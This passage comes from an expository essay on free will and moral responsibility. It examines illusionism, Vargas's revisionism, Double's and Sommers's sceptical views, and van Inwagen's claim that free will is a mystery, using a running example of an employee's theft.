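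An article on the website Naturalism.org, *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?*, objects that illusionism could motivate systematic deception, in which an educated minority would keep the truth from everyone else without first finding out whether the truth does any harm. Smilansky could answer that leaving a false belief alone differs from planting it. But a teacher whose pupil asks whether she could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances has to tell her the truth, avoid the question or lie. *Choose Your Illusion* also argues that people who have already seen through the illusion can only pretend or deceive themselves.

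Illusionism also works against Smilansky's dualism. He wants us to punish less harshly because wrongdoers are partly victims of how they were formed, but judges and voters who still believe in libertarian free will won't see this reason for leniency. Lenman concludes that if there is this much truth in the sceptic's view, we should be especially unwilling to suppress it.

### Changing what "responsible" means

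The American philosopher Manuel Vargas defends revisionism in *Four Views on Free Will*, which he wrote with Fischer, Kane and Pereboom. He distinguishes what people believe about responsibility from what they ought to believe. He thinks the ordinary concept is partly libertarian, as incompatibilists say, but he sees no good evidence that anyone has libertarian freedom, so he proposes to correct the concept. Similarly, when chemists discovered that water was a compound and not an element, people changed their beliefs about water but did not conclude that water did not exist.

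On Vargas's revised account, Ruth is responsible if, in her circumstances, she was able to recognise moral considerations and govern herself by them. Praising and blaming people is justified because these practices, taken as a whole, make us better at doing this. Her employer therefore only has to apply norms that are good for people to live by, and doesn't have to work out whether blaming Ruth will improve her. This makes Vargas's view more plausible than Schlick's, which tied responsibility to whether punishment could influence the offender's motives.

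Vargas can keep claims 1 and 2 in this revised sense. He has to reject claim 3, because Ruth's theft can come from her ability to respond to moral considerations even if it also follows from facts that did not come from that ability. He can reject claim 5 as well, since an undetermined act could come from the same ability. Many compatibilists would agree, but they usually add that the revised sense is what people meant all along. Vargas doesn't need to add this, so surveys in which most people give incompatibilist answers don't count against his view.

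Critics can reply by comparing responsibility to witches. When people stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there were no witches, rather than that witches were ordinary women without magical powers. Whether responsibility is more like water or witches depends on how many of the concept's uses would survive the revision. Vargas can still distinguish Ruth from Owen, the kleptomaniac, and explain why her employer may demand an apology. But if she deserves blame only under norms that we adopt for their effects, he has given up basic desert, and with it the retributivist's reason for making her suffer.

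### No consistent concept, or no universal one

Richard Double draws a more negative conclusion in *The Non-Reality of Free Will* (1991). He argues that the term "free will" refers to nothing, because the judgments behind our use of it conflict so badly that no ability could satisfy them all, and nothing makes one set of them authoritative. In a later book he adds that a philosopher's choice of theory depends partly on what she wants philosophy to do, such as support ordinary morality or extend the scientific picture of the world. If Double is right, it is a mistake to ask which of the five claims is false, because the answer depends on a choice of meaning that no fact can settle.

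A word can still refer to something real when people's ideas about it are inconsistent, though. People who called whales fish had inconsistent ideas about fish, and biologists resolved the inconsistency. Double can reply that biologists could discover real similarities between animals, whereas disputes about free will are partly about whom to blame. But he still has to account for the real difference in self-control between Ruth and Owen. He can accept the difference and deny only that it makes one of them free and the other unfree. In that case, courts could carry on much as before, but they would have trouble justifying retribution.

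In *Relative Justice* (2012), Tamler Sommers argues that the conditions for responsibility vary between cultures. In some cultures that prize honour, a family may avenge a killing by attacking the killer's brother or cousin, who had nothing to do with it. If people there think the cousin is a proper target of blame, they reject claim 2. Sommers argues that such disagreements would survive even if everyone knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, because people would still start from different intuitions. He concludes that no set of conditions for responsibility is correct for everyone. A responsibility sceptic thinks claim 1 is false everywhere, but Sommers denies that there is any culture-independent fact about whether it is true.

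Perhaps the avengers don't blame the cousin. Where there are no police, the threat of revenge gives families a strong reason to control their members, and people could carry out the threat while admitting that the cousin did nothing wrong. If people see the custom as a matter of justice, Sommers can answer that deterrence explains how it arose but not how they see it. The surveys that found similar intuitions in many countries don't settle this, because their questions were about responsibility for one's own actions, not for a relative's.

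Sommers can condemn the revenge because of the misery it causes. It is harder to accept that, on his view, he can't say the avengers are mistaken, as a matter of universal fact, in holding the cousin responsible. Nobody has been able to test whether disagreement about responsibility would survive perfect information, and many people will be less confident that it would than that the cousin is blameless.

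### Van Inwagen's mystery

Van Inwagen thinks there is a fact about whether people are to blame, and that we know it. He accepts claims 1 to 4 and rejects claim 5. In his "Author's Preface to the French Translation" of his 1983 book, which the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2024) reproduces, he writes that he has no idea what is wrong with the argument for claim 5. He calls free will a mystery because no philosopher understands it yet, and leaves open whether anyone ever could. In a lecture printed in Jansen and Näger's *Peter van Inwagen* (2018), he says he has given up on the problem because it is too hard for him.

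He rejects claim 5 in particular because he thinks doing so leaves the smallest mystery, though he allows that others may disagree. In *The Powers of Rational Beings*, a chapter of his *Metaphysics* (2009), he argues that every position requires us to believe something that seems incredible. Compatibilists have to reject the transfer principle or one of the premises about the past and the laws. Those who deny free will have to say, in his view, that even child abuse isn't morally objectionable. He himself has to believe that an undetermined choice can be up to the person who makes it, despite the rollback argument.

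Principles that seem certain sometimes turn out to be false. If a fly moves forward at 30 kilometres an hour inside an aeroplane travelling at 800, its speed over the ground seems to be exactly 830, but according to special relativity it is very slightly less. We can also use relativity to calculate the error and explain why nobody noticed it, whereas van Inwagen has no comparable replacement for claim 5. The example is just as useful to compatibilists, who can argue that the transfer principle is the one that seems certain but is false.

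He also argues that people can't deliberate without believing that they have more than one option. Suppose you are wondering whether to leave a room when you hear a click that may have been someone locking the only door. You can decide to try the door, but you can no longer deliberate about whether to leave. He admits, however, that evolution might have given us a belief in free will because we can't function without it, whether or not it is true. So our inability to give up this belief is not evidence that it is true.

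He therefore relies heavily on how certain it seems that some bad things are people's fault. That is very hard to deny, but sceptics such as Pereboom can accept that Ruth was at fault without accepting basic desert. The certainty of her fault supports claim 1 against them only if fault includes basic desert.

Van Inwagen's view also makes free choices rare. He argues in *Thinking about Free Will* (2017) that someone who sees every reason to do one thing and no reason to do another isn't able to do the other. She is free only when her reasons conflict and she finds no obvious answer. He explains most blame by tracing it to earlier choices. A corrupt politician who can no longer refuse a bribe may be responsible for the deaths of four children in an unsafe building, because he once freely made the choices that corrupted him. If it seemed obvious to Ruth that she should take the money, her guilt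 would depend on something she had done before. Dennett thanked van Inwagen for this argument, calling it a "lovely *reductio*" of incompatibilism.

Others doubt that "mystery" is the right word. Rähme prefers to call free will a hard problem, because it involves many concepts that philosophers have yet to explain properly. *Some Free Thinking about 'Thinking about Free Will'* suggests that the flaw may be the assumption, in the argument against compatibilism, that nobody can do anything about the past. Van Inwagen says that nobody has even a plausible candidate for a flaw in any of the arguments, though he doubts that many philosophers will agree. Lewis's reply to the Consequence Argument is at least a candidate, and anyone who finds it plausible has much less reason to think that free will is a mystery.
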